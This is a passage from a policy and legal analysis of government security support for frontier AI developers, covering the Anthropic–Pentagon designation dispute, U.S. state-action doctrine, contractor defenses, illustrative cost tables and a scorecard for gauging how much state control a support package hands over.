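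On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are thin evidence. No decision on the petition had become public by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law still stood.

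### What a refusal now risks

The Constitution gives a developer little protection for refusing a term. It gives more protection for what the developer says publicly about the dispute, but only if the developer can prove that officials acted because of that speech. Anthropic could prove this in California because the president and the secretary had posted their reasons online. More careful officials would cite only the contract term, which would make retaliation harder to prove.

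The D.C. Circuit's reasoning applies beyond Anthropic. Every developer shapes its next model through training, so any developer that supplies the Pentagon and insists on usage limits could face the same designation. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated too. The secretary of war is also one of the four officials responsible for the security partnerships under NSPM-11, so a developer could be negotiating for threat warnings with the department that can exclude it.

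The damage can be large even if the designation is narrow. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked about the measures, which the company estimated could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. In court, the Justice Department took a milder position than Hegseth had in his announcement. It said the section 3252 designation wouldn't stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. By then, many customers had already had to decide whether to keep using Claude.

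A developer should negotiate in writing, explain a refusal in terms of what its model can do reliably, and offer to help the agency move to another supplier. Lin relied on evidence of all three. It can also ask for a clause before the bargaining starts:

"The agency shall not treat refusal of a proposed term as evidence of a supply-chain risk. Before recommending any exclusion, it shall give the developer its unclassified evidence and 30 days to respond, unless the agency certifies an emergency in writing."

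The clause can't remove a power that Congress gave the secretary, and it wouldn't bind other agencies. But an agency that broke it would find it harder to convince a court that it acted in good faith. Officials lose little by accepting the clause, since they could still buy from someone else under both rulings.

### State aid in Europe

European Union subsidy law focuses first on competition rather than the recipient's rights. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union generally prohibits state aid that favors particular companies and could distort trade between member countries. Governments must usually notify the European Commission and wait for approval before they pay. The Commission checks whether the aid is necessary, changes what the company does, and is no larger than needed.

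Some conditions make approval easier under this test. A duty to return excess profits, for instance, limits the aid to what the company needs. A duty to buy security equipment only from domestic suppliers could block approval of the whole measure, because it would breach single-market rules. Free test attacks could count as aid too, if a government gave them to one developer and not its rivals. Member states can invoke an exception for essential security interests, but for production and trade it covers only military goods, so a commercial model may not qualify.

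If a government pays unlawful aid that the European Commission later finds incompatible with the single market, the developer normally has to repay it with interest, even if the mistake was the government's. A European support agreement should therefore require the Commission's approval before the first payment.

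## When support makes a developer part of the state in law

The Constitution protects private companies from the government, which is how Anthropic won its case in California. But if security support ties a developer closely enough to the government, a court may treat some of the developer's conduct as the government's own. American lawyers call this state action, and the developer would have to respect other people's constitutional rights in that conduct. A user who lost an account over a political opinion or an employee fired for speaking out could then bring a free-speech claim against the company.

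Close ties to the government could also give the public a right to see the company's records, or protect the company from some lawsuits because it was following official instructions. The legal test is different for each consequence, so a company can count as part of the government for one and as private for another.

Amtrak, the passenger railroad that Congress created in 1970, is part of the government for some legal purposes but not others. Under the statute, Amtrak isn't a government agency, but the Supreme Court held in 1995 that it must still respect free speech. The Court confirmed in 2015 that such a label counts on matters within Congress's control but doesn't settle a company's constitutional status. The D.C. Circuit decided in 2004 that an allegedly false bill sent to Amtrak had not gone to the government for purposes of the False Claims Act.

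### Funding and regulation

The leading recent case on state action is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's public-access cable channels, which must carry anyone's programs. Two producers made a film accusing the nonprofit of neglecting East Harlem. The nonprofit aired the film but later suspended the producers, who sued on free-speech grounds.

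The Court ruled five to four that the nonprofit was private. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion lists three main ways a private body can become a state actor. It may do a job that only governments have traditionally done, the government may compel it to take a particular action, or the two may act jointly. Very few jobs meet the first test. Running elections does, but supplying electricity and running nursing homes do not. Protecting a model from spies probably doesn't either, since companies have always guarded their own secrets.

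Subsidies, contracts, licenses and heavy regulation don't by themselves make a private company part of the state in law. The rule on subsidies comes largely from two Supreme Court cases decided in 1982. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, teachers said a private school had fired them for their speech. The school got more than 90% of its budget from public funds, but the Court found no state action because officials had not influenced the firings. In *Blum v. Yaretsky*, nursing-home patients whose bills the state paid objected to being transferred to cheaper care. They lost because doctors and administrators, rather than the state, had decided who should move.

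A frontier developer that receives $40 million a year is far less dependent on public money than that school was. Whether a decision is state action depends on who made it. If an agency orders a developer to close the accounts of users who criticize the military, the closures are state action even if the developer gets no money. The same closures are not state action if the developer makes them under its own rules, however large the subsidy.

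### Control of the board

In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp* (1995), an artist brought a free-speech claim against Amtrak for refusing to display a political photomontage on a billboard he had rented in New York's Penn Station. The Supreme Court ruled against Amtrak, holding that a corporation is part of the government if the government creates it by special law, does so to pursue governmental aims, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

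Courts interpret the requirement of permanent government control strictly. In 2008 a federal regulator took control of Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, to save it from collapse. Caroline Herron, a contractor, later said that Fannie Mae had ended her work because she criticized how it ran a program for struggling homeowners. In *Herron v. Fannie Mae*, the D.C. Circuit held that she had no First Amendment claim (Sentelle, 2017). The control had no end date and had already lasted almost nine years, but the court considered it temporary because its purpose was to restore the company to health. The First Circuit agreed, and the Treasury's ownership rights in the company made no difference, according to WBK's *1st Circuit Holds Fannie and Freddie Are Not Government Actors*.

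The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fannie Mae Is Not a Government Actor for Constitutional Purposes* doubts that the law should treat temporary control differently from permanent control, and Goldman, in *The Indefinite Conservatorship of Fannie Mae*, argues that indefinite control amounts to state action. Their criticism is persuasive, since the chance that the government will one day give up control doesn't help someone who loses work for speaking out. But several appeals courts have rejected this argument, so a developer's lawyers can't count on the law changing.

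Under the *Lebron* test, even a permanent government majority on the board might not make a frontier developer part of the government, because private founders created the company. Congress could still make an existing company public by giving it enough public duties, a possibility that another appeals court has recognized. A plaintiff could also rely on *Brentwood Academy v. Tennessee Secondary School Athletic Association* (2001). The association was a private body that ran high-school sports, but 84% of its member schools were public, public-school officials ran it, and its staff could join the state pension system. The Supreme Court held five to four that the association was so "entwined" with the state that the Constitution applied to it.

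A single government director or observer falls far short of either case. In *Halleck*, the majority found the nonprofit private even though, as the dissent pointed out, a city official had picked seven of its initial directors and still picked two.

A banned user who proves state action can still lose. The sports association went back to the Supreme Court in 2007 and won, because its recruiting rule didn't violate the school's free speech rights. If the developer acted with the federal government, the user would mostly be asking a judge to restore the account, because the Supreme Court doesn't let people sue federal agencies or private companies for damages directly under the Constitution. An 1871 civil rights law could allow damages if the developer had acted with a state government instead.

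### The Ackerman case

The tests are easier to meet in disputes about searches. In April 2013 Walter Ackerman sent an email with four images through AOL, his internet provider. AOL's filter found that the hash of one image matched that of a picture its employees had already identified as child pornography. AOL blocked the email, closed his account and, as federal law required, sent a report with the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a private nonprofit. An analyst there opened the email, looked at all four images and alerted the police in Kansas, who searched Ackerman's home with a warrant and found more child pornography.

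Ackerman pleaded guilty but kept the right to argue that the center had searched his email without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and its agents, so the court had to decide whether the center was part of the government or acting as its agent. Gorsuch (2016), then an appeals judge, decided in *United States v. Ackerman* that it was probably both.

The center looked like a governmental entity mainly because Congress had given it powers no other private body had. Providers had to report known child pornography to the center and nobody else, or face penalties. Once it confirmed receipt, they had to preserve the evidence as if the government had asked them to. Its staff could knowingly receive and view images that would get other people prosecuted. The federal government also provided up to 75% of its budget, the FBI and other agencies had offices in its building,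 and almost a quarter of its directors represented government agencies or law enforcement.

Gorsuch held that even if the center wasn't a governmental entity, it had acted as the government's agent. He relied on *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), a case about drug tests for railroad workers. Federal rules required some tests and merely allowed others. The Supreme Court treated both kinds as government searches because officials had encouraged, endorsed and participated in them, even though the railroads had their own reasons for wanting sober crews. But Gorsuch's appeals court had earlier held that Oklahoma's licensing and regulation of bounty hunters weren't enough to make them government agents when they searched a home.

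The government also argued that the center had only repeated AOL's search, which would not have counted as a new search. But the center had opened the email, which AOL never did, and looked at three images that the filter hadn't flagged. Gorsuch added that opening the email was a kind of trespass. One of the three judges didn't join that part of the opinion, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Tenth Circuit* called it "somewhat puzzling".

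Ackerman lost in the end. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2020), the Tenth Circuit assumed that the search had violated his rights but let prosecutors use the evidence, because the center had relied in good faith on the statutes and no court had yet called it governmental in 2013. The 2016 ruling is also a weaker precedent than it seems, since the government barely argued that the center was private. Its reasoning about agents matters most for AI, because it doesn't depend on a special statute.

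### A developer that scans conversations

A developer might scan users' conversations for attempts to build biological weapons and report what it finds to the FBI. If it scans for its own reasons, it's probably acting privately, even if a law requires the reports. The trial judge in Ackerman's case found that AOL itself was a private actor, and the federal reporting law expressly doesn't require providers to look for illegal images.

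A support agreement that required scanning would probably make the developer the government's agent for those searches. Under *Skinner*, an agreement that only encouraged scanning, for example by paying a bonus for each useful report, might do the same. If the scanning filter wrongly flagged one conversation in a million and users had a billion conversations a day, officials would receive a thousand innocent conversations daily.

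The government could lose as well, since a judge might exclude the evidence against a real terrorist. The good-faith exception that saved Ackerman's prosecution would be harder to use, because a contract isn't a statute and both sides would know about the *Ackerman* ruling. Prosecutors would still have other arguments, since a true emergency can excuse a warrantless search and the developer's terms of service may leave users with little expectation of privacy. The trial judge ruled against Ackerman on the second point, but the appeals court didn't decide it.

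The safest clause keeps the decision to scan with the developer:

"The developer decides whether and how to scan users' conversations, and no support depends on its decision. When it reports a suspected crime, it shall send only messages that its own staff have read."

Officials who want the rest of the conversation can then ask for a warrant. The duties to report stolen weights don't raise this problem, because they concern the developer's own property.

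Requiring a developer to monitor its staff is easier to defend than requiring it to scan users. The Supreme Court treated the railroad drug tests as government searches but upheld them without warrants, because impaired crews could kill people. For similar reasons, courts would probably uphold a rule requiring the developer to record every time an employee opens the model weights.

### Public records

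The Freedom of Information Act gives the public a right to request records from federal agencies. Federal funding alone doesn't extend that right to a private recipient's records. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that raw data from a federally funded diabetes study weren't agency records. The agency had a right to obtain the data but had never done so.

Government control of a company doesn't necessarily make the company's files subject to disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac didn't have to release the companies' records of political contributions. The regulator legally controlled the records, but nobody there had read or relied on them. Resident examiners at an AI developer would read and rely on many of its records. Keeping their findings on a machine at the developer's site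 would therefore make disclosure less likely but wouldn't rule it out. The Act's exemptions should still protect the most sensitive files.

A government-appointed board majority is riskier, because the Act also covers any "Government controlled corporation". In 1976, when the president appointed Freddie Mac's whole board, the D.C. Circuit put it in that category. Freddie Mac also had a federal charter, so the argument for including a privately founded developer is weaker. If a court did accept that argument, competitors and journalists could request the developer's internal emails. A few states, including Connecticut, also apply their records laws to private bodies that work much like public agencies.

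### Defenses for contractors

A company that does what the government tells it to do can sometimes avoid liability for the harm that results. The rule comes from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940), in which a contractor building dikes on the Missouri River had washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor wasn't liable because the government had validly authorized the work.

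In February 2026 the Court unanimously held that this protection, which comes from *Yearsley*, is a defense that contractors may have to prove at trial, not a right to avoid trial. Immigration detainees had sued GEO Group, which runs a detention center in Colorado, over allegedly forced labor. GEO argued that it shared the government's immunity and, when the trial judge disagreed, that it could appeal immediately. The justices rejected the immediate appeal. Mann's *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal* quotes Justice Elena Kagan's statement that sovereign immunity "belongs alone to the Government". The United States had filed a brief supporting the detainees, according to FBT Gibbons' *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*.

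GEO's defense had failed in the trial court because the immigration agency hadn't explicitly required the disputed policies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*. AI developers would often have the same problem. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. Even if government testers had examined the model and raised no objection, the developer couldn't claim that they had told it to release the model.

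The developer would have a better argument if officials had designed the safeguard that failed. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine pilot had drowned because he couldn't get out of his crashed helicopter, and his father sued the maker over the design of the escape hatch. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that a military supplier isn't liable for a design defect if three things are true:

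- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment met them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't.

Courts disagree about whether *Boyle* applies outside military equipment, so it might not cover a commercial chatbot. Sacilotto, Walsh and Obermeier (2026), in *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, expect the GEO ruling to prompt a closer look at *Boyle* too. For now, a clause such as "The filter shall block requests on the attached list" is more likely to help the developer in court than "The developer shall maintain strong safeguards".

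### False claims and officials who knew

A close relationship with the government doesn't protect a developer from the False Claims Act, but it can make a case against the developer harder to prove. The government must show that the developer's broken promise mattered to the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that when officials pay in full despite knowing about a violation, their payment is very strong evidence that the violation didn't matter.

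Resident examiners will know about many violations. If an examiner learns in March that the access alarms are off, and the agency makes its full quarterly payment in April, the developer has a good defense to a later claim about the alarms. The agency should therefore object in writing before it pays, or hold back part of the money.

The Act can also apply to the developer's suppliers. Since 2009 it has covered false bills sent to a private recipient of federal money, if the money is meant to advance a government program. The government could therefore sue a security firm that charged a subsidized developer for guards it never provided.

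### Officials inside the company

A federal examiner working at a developer's office is still a federal employee, so the Fourth Amendment limits what she may search. If she asks one of the company's engineers to look up a journalist's conversations and he does, he is probably acting as the government's agent, even though the company is otherwise private. The agreement should prohibit such requests without a warrant or another legal order.

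Not everything an official does counts as the government's act. In *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), a city manager deleted comments from his own Facebook page. As Freedom Forum's *‘Congress Shall Make No Law’* explains, the Supreme Court asked whether the official had actual authority to act for the government and was using it at the time. By that standard, an examiner who complains about the developer on her personal account is probably speaking for herself.

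If a government examiner negligently ruins a training run, the developer would normally have to sue the United States instead of the examiner. It might lose, because the law bars many claims over officials' policy judgments. A developer that admits examiners should ask the agency to pay for any damage they cause, and should ask the same for damage during government tests.

Officials on a board need separate treatment. A single government director doesn't make the board's decisions the government's, since the others can outvote her.

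### Three packages compared

The table applies these rules to three hypothetical support packages. In the first, a developer gets $40 million a year and reports breaches. In the second, it also admits resident examiners and must scan users' conversations. In the third, the government appoints four of the developer's seven directors but requires no scanning and places no examiners.

| Consequence | Cash with reporting | Examiners and required scanning | Board majority |
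|---|---|---|---|
| Free-speech claims by users and staff | Very unlikely to succeed | Possible for decisions that officials ordered | Uncertain, but stronger if Congress makes the control permanent |
| Fourth Amendment limits on scanning | None if the developer chooses to scan | Probably apply | Probably apply if the government's directors order scanning |
| Public records | Reports that the agency holds | Also files that examiners use | Possibly the company's own files |
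| Contractor defenses | Almost none | Possible for harm caused by following precise instructions | None from the appointments alone |
| False-claims liability | Full liability for knowingly false certificates | Harder to prove if examiners knew and the agency kept paying | Harder to prove if the directors told the agency and it kept paying |
| Officials inside | None | Federal employees acting for the government | Directors who owe duties to the company |

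The second package is the most likely to create a constitutional problem soon because of its scanning clause, even though it gives the government no shares or votes. The third gives officials far more power over the company, but a court might still treat the company as private. A package's constitutional risk therefore depends on more than who owns or runs the developer.

### Whether public-law duties would be welcome

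Some people want courts to apply the Constitution to more private bodies. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her *Halleck* dissent that New York's duty to respect free speech didn't disappear when it handed the public-access channels to a nonprofit. The paper *Is the State Action Doctrine Our Law?* goes further, arguing that the Supreme Court never properly asked whether the Constitution constrains only state actors. There is a clear case for applying the Constitution to AI developers, because more than a billion people use their models and a government that protects and influences a developer could get it to silence users whom officials couldn't lawfully silence themselves.

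The argument against a broader state-action doctrine is that it would give the state more power over private life. BeVier and Harrison (2010) observe that the Constitution consists overwhelmingly of rules about government. Kavanaugh warned in *Halleck* that expanding the doctrine would restrict individual liberty and private enterprise. A developer that became part of the government would probably also lose its free-speech rights against it. Anthropic, for example, sued the Pentagon for retaliation, which it probably could not have done if the courts had considered it part of the government.

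Others worry that companies will get the advantages of being close to the state without the state's duties. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* warns that more companies will demand "public capital without accountability" if the Intel deal becomes a model. The contractor defenses could make this worse. If a developer followed official specifications and its model harmed somebody, *Boyle* might protect the developer from liability while sovereign immunity protected the government, leaving the victim without compensation. *The Shareholder President* adds that the agencies dealing with such companies are losing their independence from the White House, which leaves fewer checks between a president and the company.

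The worry about immunity is fair but easy to overstate after the GEO ruling, because most support agreements wouldn't give a developer the precise instructions it needs for a defense. The developer's lack of duties to users is the bigger problem. Under current doctrine, a developer could take public money, report to several agencies and follow their informal advice about whom to ban, and its users might never be able to prove the government was responsible.

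Courts are unlikely to fix this, but legislatures can. The law professor Huhn defends the state action doctrine by arguing that people should decide democratically which constitutional principles bind private bodies. In Britain, the Human Rights Act covers private bodies that perform public functions, but in 2007 the country's highest court decided that it didn't cover a private care home looking after residents whom a local council had placed there. Parliament reversed that result the next year.

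Until Congress acts, a support agreement can give users one useful protection:

"If an official asks the developer to close or restrict a user's account, the developer shall tell the user within 30 days which agency asked and why. The agency may delay this notice only with a court's permission."

Most users who lose an account aren't spies. Security agencies will object that the notice could warn those who are, but they can ask a judge to delay it in those cases.

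## Judging a whole package: will developers accept it, and how much control does it hand over

Conditions that look harmless one at a time can add up to a package that no developer would sign, or to one that a developer signs gladly and that puts officials in charge of the company's main decisions. A drafter therefore has to check whether the developer gains from the whole package and how much control it gives the government.

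### When a developer would accept

A developer that thinks only about its finances will join if the support is worth more to it than what it loses from the conditions through delay, disclosed secrets, reduced investment and less freedom to decide. It should compare joining with its best alternative, which may be to pay for its own security, stay less secure, or move abroad.

Suppose the $200 billion developer from the earlier example has a 5% chance each year of losing its weights to a spy. (All figures here are illustrative.) A theft would cost it $4 billion in lost business, so its expected loss is $200 million a year. It could cut the chance to 3% by spending $120 million a year on security, but it would still expect to lose $120 million a year to theft, so its total cost would rise to $240 million. If a theft would also do $20 billion of harm to the public, the better security would save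 the public an expected $400 million a year, which gives the government a reason to pay for it even though the developer has none.

Moving abroad is the developer's worst choice. If the move cost $2 billion, spread over ten years, the developer would pay $200 million a year and still face the same spies. It might not escape American orders either. The June 2026 export directive applied to foreign nationals outside the United States and even to Anthropic's foreign staff, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI.

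The table compares three packages with the alternative of staying less secure, in millions of dollars a year. The light package offers threat warnings and test attacks. The middle one adds vetting, joint research and $40 million in cash, and the heavy one adds a secure site worth $100 million a year.

| | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of theft with the support | 3% | 2% | 1% |
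| Saving from fewer thefts | 80 | 120 | 160 |
| Cash and use of the site | 0 | 40 | 140 |
| Disclosure: reports, then inspections, then resident examiners | −20 | −30 | −60 |
| Delay: 0, 3 and 3 extra days per release | 0 | −90 | −90 |
| Investors: no terms, then insulation, then caps | 0 | −10 | −190 |
| Priority on compute | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Government veto over releases | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| **Net gain** | **+60** | **+27** | **−146** |

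The developer accepts the light package easily. The middle package is a close call that depends on how long testing delays each release. If a day's delay costs $10 million and the developer releases three models a year, each extra day of testing per release costs $30 million a year. After the other conditions, the package is still worth $117 million a year to the developer, so it can tolerate just under four extra days per release. If testing added ten days, the developer would lose $183 million a year by accepting, so it would refuse.

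The developer would reject the heavy package because of its caps on foreign investment, which cost it the $950 million from the earlier example, spread over five years. Even without the government's veto over releases, the developer would lose $46 million a year. But if the government kept the veto and replaced the caps with rules that keep investors away from secrets, which would cost $10 million a year, the developer would gain $34 million a year and accept the package. A developer's consent is therefore poor evidence that a package is sensible.

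The chance of theft is the least certain number. If it were twice as high, and the support reduced it by the same proportion, the heavy package would go from a loss of $146 million to a gain of $14 million. Officials know more about this risk than developers do, so a frank briefing about foreign spies could do more to persuade developers to accept than extra cash. But officials also have a reason to exaggerate the risk, because the package looks better to developers who think theft is more likely.

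A 5% stake in this developer would be worth $10 billion, or about 33 years of the heavy package's benefits, so a developer that offers one presumably wants something else in return, such as goodwill. President Trump said in early June 2026 that the government might take stakes in AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). The 5% proposal that Moon relayed came about four weeks later.

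### Pressure outside the contract

The table assumes that nothing happens to a developer that refuses. If refusing instead brought a 10% chance each year of something like the Pentagon's supply-chain designation, at a cost of $2 billion, it would have an expected cost of $200 million a year. The heavy package would then go from a loss of $146 million to a gain of $54 million, though its terms are unchanged. The $2 billion figure is plausible, since Anthropic said that government retaliation could cost it billions, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*.

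A law can change the developer's alternatives too. If Congress required every developer to cut its risk of theft to 3%, staying less secure would no longer be an option, and each package would be worth $40 million more. The difference is that Congress would have voted on the rule, and it would apply to every developer.

Informal pressure is harder to measure than the terms of a contract. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes one example, a supposedly voluntary government role in choosing early users. RUSI argues that the June directive showed officials can also order companies to do what they now offer voluntarily, and that a company that has just received a supply-chain designation has little leverage to refuse.

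Anthropic has described such pressure to investors. According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), its prospectus warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on AI safety. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company thinks the Pentagon dispute could damage its reputation however the lawsuits end. A prospectus lists nearly everything that could go wrong, so this is weak evidence that more retaliation will come. But a company that believes it might come will take that risk into account when it bargains.

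An agreement can at least put the pressure on record:

"A request that goes beyond this agreement has no effect until an official puts it in writing and names its legal basis. The developer shall log every such request, and the agency shall send the log to the named congressional committees every six months."

### Scoring the control

A drafter can estimate how much control a package hands over by asking who can know what the developer does, who can stop it, who can use its models and chips, who takes the profit, and whether the developer can leave. On the scale below, 0 means the government has no power of that kind, 1 a narrow power, 2 a broad power, and 3 the final say. For the last question, a higher score means it is harder for the developer to leave.

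| | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can know? | 1: officials read breach reports | 2: inspectors see anything relevant to security | 3: resident examiners see everything as it happens |
| Who can stop? | 0: only the developer | 1: testing holds each release for three days | 3: the agency can block any release |
| Who can use? | 0: officials are ordinary customers | 1: they get priority in listed emergencies | 2: their priority extends to training chips |
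| Who takes the profit? | 0: private owners | 0: private owners | 0: private owners |
| Can the developer leave? | 0: at a month's notice | 1: at six months' notice | 2: only after building another secure site |

A package should count as partial state control if the government scores 3 on stopping or using, or if it scores at least 2 on both leaving and any other question. Adding up the scores instead would be misleading, since a government that can block every release has a lot of control even if it scores 0 on everything else. The heavy package meets both conditions. Replacing its investment caps made it acceptable to the developer but didn't lower any of its scores.

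The drafter should also write the name of the responsible official next to each power, because a package that looks balanced may give several powers to the same person. The Commerce Department, for example, houses CAISI, imposed the June export controls and negotiated the Intel deal, so its secretary already has three ways to influence a developer before any support agreement adds another.

### Soft nationalization

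In 2024, AI governance researchers proposed the term "soft nationalization" for growing government control of private AI developers through many separate measures, without a transfer of ownership. They thought a takeover like the Manhattan Project, which others had predicted, was unlikely because the leading labs are tied to some of the world's largest companies and a takeover could damage the American lead. They expected officials to combine measures such as board seats, reporting duties, staff clearances and limits on customers as security worries grew, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

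The claim that control can grow without ownership has held up well. The US government's stake in Intel scores 1 on profit but close to 0 on stopping company decisions, because the government has to vote with the board on nearly everything. Its golden share in US Steel scores 0 on profit but 3 on stopping plant closures. In June 2026, the government took Anthropic's best models off the market without owning any of the company.

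The Cairo Review concluded that month that soft nationalization was already underway. It describes an escalation in which officials first get to see what developers are doing, then require permission for some releases, and then tie developers into classified work and government facilities. The light, middle and heavy packages roughly match these stages. The article expects a move toward the last stage or beyond if a model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, if officials learn too late about a big advance, if the military comes to depend on frontier models, or if China makes a breakthrough.

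Other events fit less well, because control hasn't grown steadily. President Trump rescinded the Biden reporting rules in January 2025, the administration cut its proposed 90-day review to 30 days before he signed the order, and the export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days. A California court struck down one of the Pentagon's designations. The 2024 researchers expected Washington to avoid measures that would hold back American AI, yet the June shutdown also affected American users. The Cairo Review's suggestion that control advances through improvised responses to crises fits this record better than a planned sequence does.

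Critics of the term "soft nationalization" objected from the start that it was too broad, since governments regulate most industries and sign contracts with many companies, and nobody calls that nationalization. The researchers conceded that the label doesn't suit many of the measures on their list, especially monitoring. The label may also lead people to oppose inspections they would otherwise accept. The term is useful for describing a move toward more government control, but it needs a threshold, like the scoring rule above, to be used to judge a particular agreement.

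Ownership may also be a poor guide to how easily the government could take control. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, first describes a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. The government could seize all of them for $200 million, or 51% for $102 million, and control the company either way. At Anthropic, the trust and the founders' company each hold one special share, and together these two shares carry nearly all the control but no claim on the company's economic value.

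The Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" for property it takes. Porcaro suggests that the price of these two shares, though probably not zero, might be far below Anthropic's target valuation of $1.4 trillion. He accepts that shareholders would sue, engineers could leave, and a court might well be skeptical of a novel approach. His argument is speculative, and nothing suggests that officials are planning such a taking. But a support agreement that keeps the government from holding ordinary shares doesn't rule it out.

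### How dependence closes the exit

A right to leave is worth little to a developer that has no other secure site. Suppose the developer accepts the heavy package without the investment caps and gains $34 million a year. Over three years it moves its best weights to the government's site, lets its own secure building run down, and hires people whose work requires clearances. To leave, it would now have to spend $600 million on another site. Even if the support had become worthless, officials could add conditions costing the developer nearly $600 million in total before leaving became cheaper. Economists call this a hold-up problem. The six months' notice in the contract is too short to help if the new site takes two years to build.

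Clearances add to the problem because they depend on the government's continued approval. If an agency withdraws a developer's facility clearance, the developer's staff lose access to classified work and threat reports, however trustworthy they are. The agency doesn't need to do this often, since delaying the renewal of a few clearances would put pressure on the developer.

The developer can protect itself by keeping a second site ready, but if that costs $30 million a year, it uses up nearly all of the $34 million gain. It is cheaper to keep at least one frontier model, and the staff who can run it, outside the government's site. The parties can also rehearse a departure on paper once a year and record how long it would take.

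Governments can also come to depend on developers. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations. The article predicts that military dependence will lead officials to demand guaranteed access and the power to override the company, even though needing its engineers also gives them a reason to treat it well. In February 2026, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum despite the company's place in classified systems, which supports that prediction.

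### Who should control the most capable models

Some people think the state should have far more control than any of these packages would give it. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to oligarchs while people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. His follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calls for expropriation and rejects any bailout of the owners. The strongest part of this case is accountability, since voters can remove a government but not the founders of an AI company.

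Even one of those founders, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that he was uncomfortable with private companies building AI, though he suggested joint governance rather than control by the government alone, according to *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026).

Ackerman also objects to AI becoming embedded in the security state. Nationalization would put the models under the executive branch, which already runs the security agencies, unless Congress created an independent body to hold them. The design of the new owner therefore matters at least as much as the seizure.

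Others expect state control to slow innovation and help China. The R Street Institute points to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airlines' routes and fares. Alfred Kahn, the economist President Carter appointed to help reform the board, concluded that it protected airlines from competition so thoroughly that the only good remedy was to abolish it. The parallel is loose, since a duty to report stolen weights doesn't set prices, but it is closer for a program that gives a few approved companies early access to new models. RUSI similarly says that being a trusted government partner can be worth money to developers and help keep competitors out.

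Foreign customers could also leave. After the June shutdown, Fortune (2026) wrote that they might gradually switch to homegrown models, but that Europe had no real alternative yet. RUSI gives the example of Singapore, whose national AI program builds on models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models have open weights, so Washington can't switch them off. Neither source measures how much business American developers have lost.

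China's behavior is some evidence against a government takeover. Beijing could seize its AI companies more easily than Washington could seize American ones, but the Cairo Review argues that Beijing prefers to steer them through computing power, standards and procurement, because a nationalized lab might lose its best researchers and fall behind. The same article makes the best argument against having almost no state role. If American officials have too little oversight now, a crisis may push them into a rushed intervention with a weak legal basis, which would probably do more damage than a moderate system agreed in advance.

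The most serious worry is that a government, or a faction inside it, could use control over AI to entrench itself. Rulers normally need many people to cooperate, including soldiers, analysts and clerks, and some of them refuse unlawful orders. If models can do much of that work, a small group that controls the models and their limits needs fewer willing people. R Street quotes the free-speech advocate Greg Lukianoff, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could let officials censor and "dominate and distort the production of knowledge". It also quotes David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, on the danger of a "Central Government AI".

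A company could try to entrench itself with the same tools, so keeping officials out entirely isn't safe either. But some forms of control are much more worrying than others. Exclusive use of a model, along with the power to change its limits in secret, makes abuse easier, while inspectors from several agencies who can see what a developer is doing make secret abuse harder for everyone, including the government. A 2 for "knowing" on the scorecard should therefore worry people less than a 2 for "using", provided more than one agency inspects the developer.

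### Safeguards and what they cost

Publishing the terms would help with nearly all of these concerns. RUSI contrasts Executive Order 14409, which uses a classified threshold, with the European Union's AI Act, whose published articles set out when officials may demand information and evaluate a model. Some details have to stay secret, such as the tests and the layout of a site. But a spy would learn very little from the list of powers, the officials who hold them and the ways to appeal.

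RUSI also wants shared standards, because a developer negotiating alone is easier to pressure than five developers with the same terms. Shared standards also limit favoritism, though they should vary with how dangerous a developer's models are, since not every developer needs resident examiners. R Street prefers generally applicable rules to special partnerships of any kind. That would remove most of the bargaining, but governments can't supply threat warnings or a red team through a general rule.

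Expiry dates stop a temporary power from becoming permanent by neglect. But they also let officials demand more at each renewal, so the agreement should renew on the old terms unless both sides agree to change them. Regular reports to Congress suit both people who want democratic control and people who fear the executive, but only if some members receive the secret parts and can act on them.

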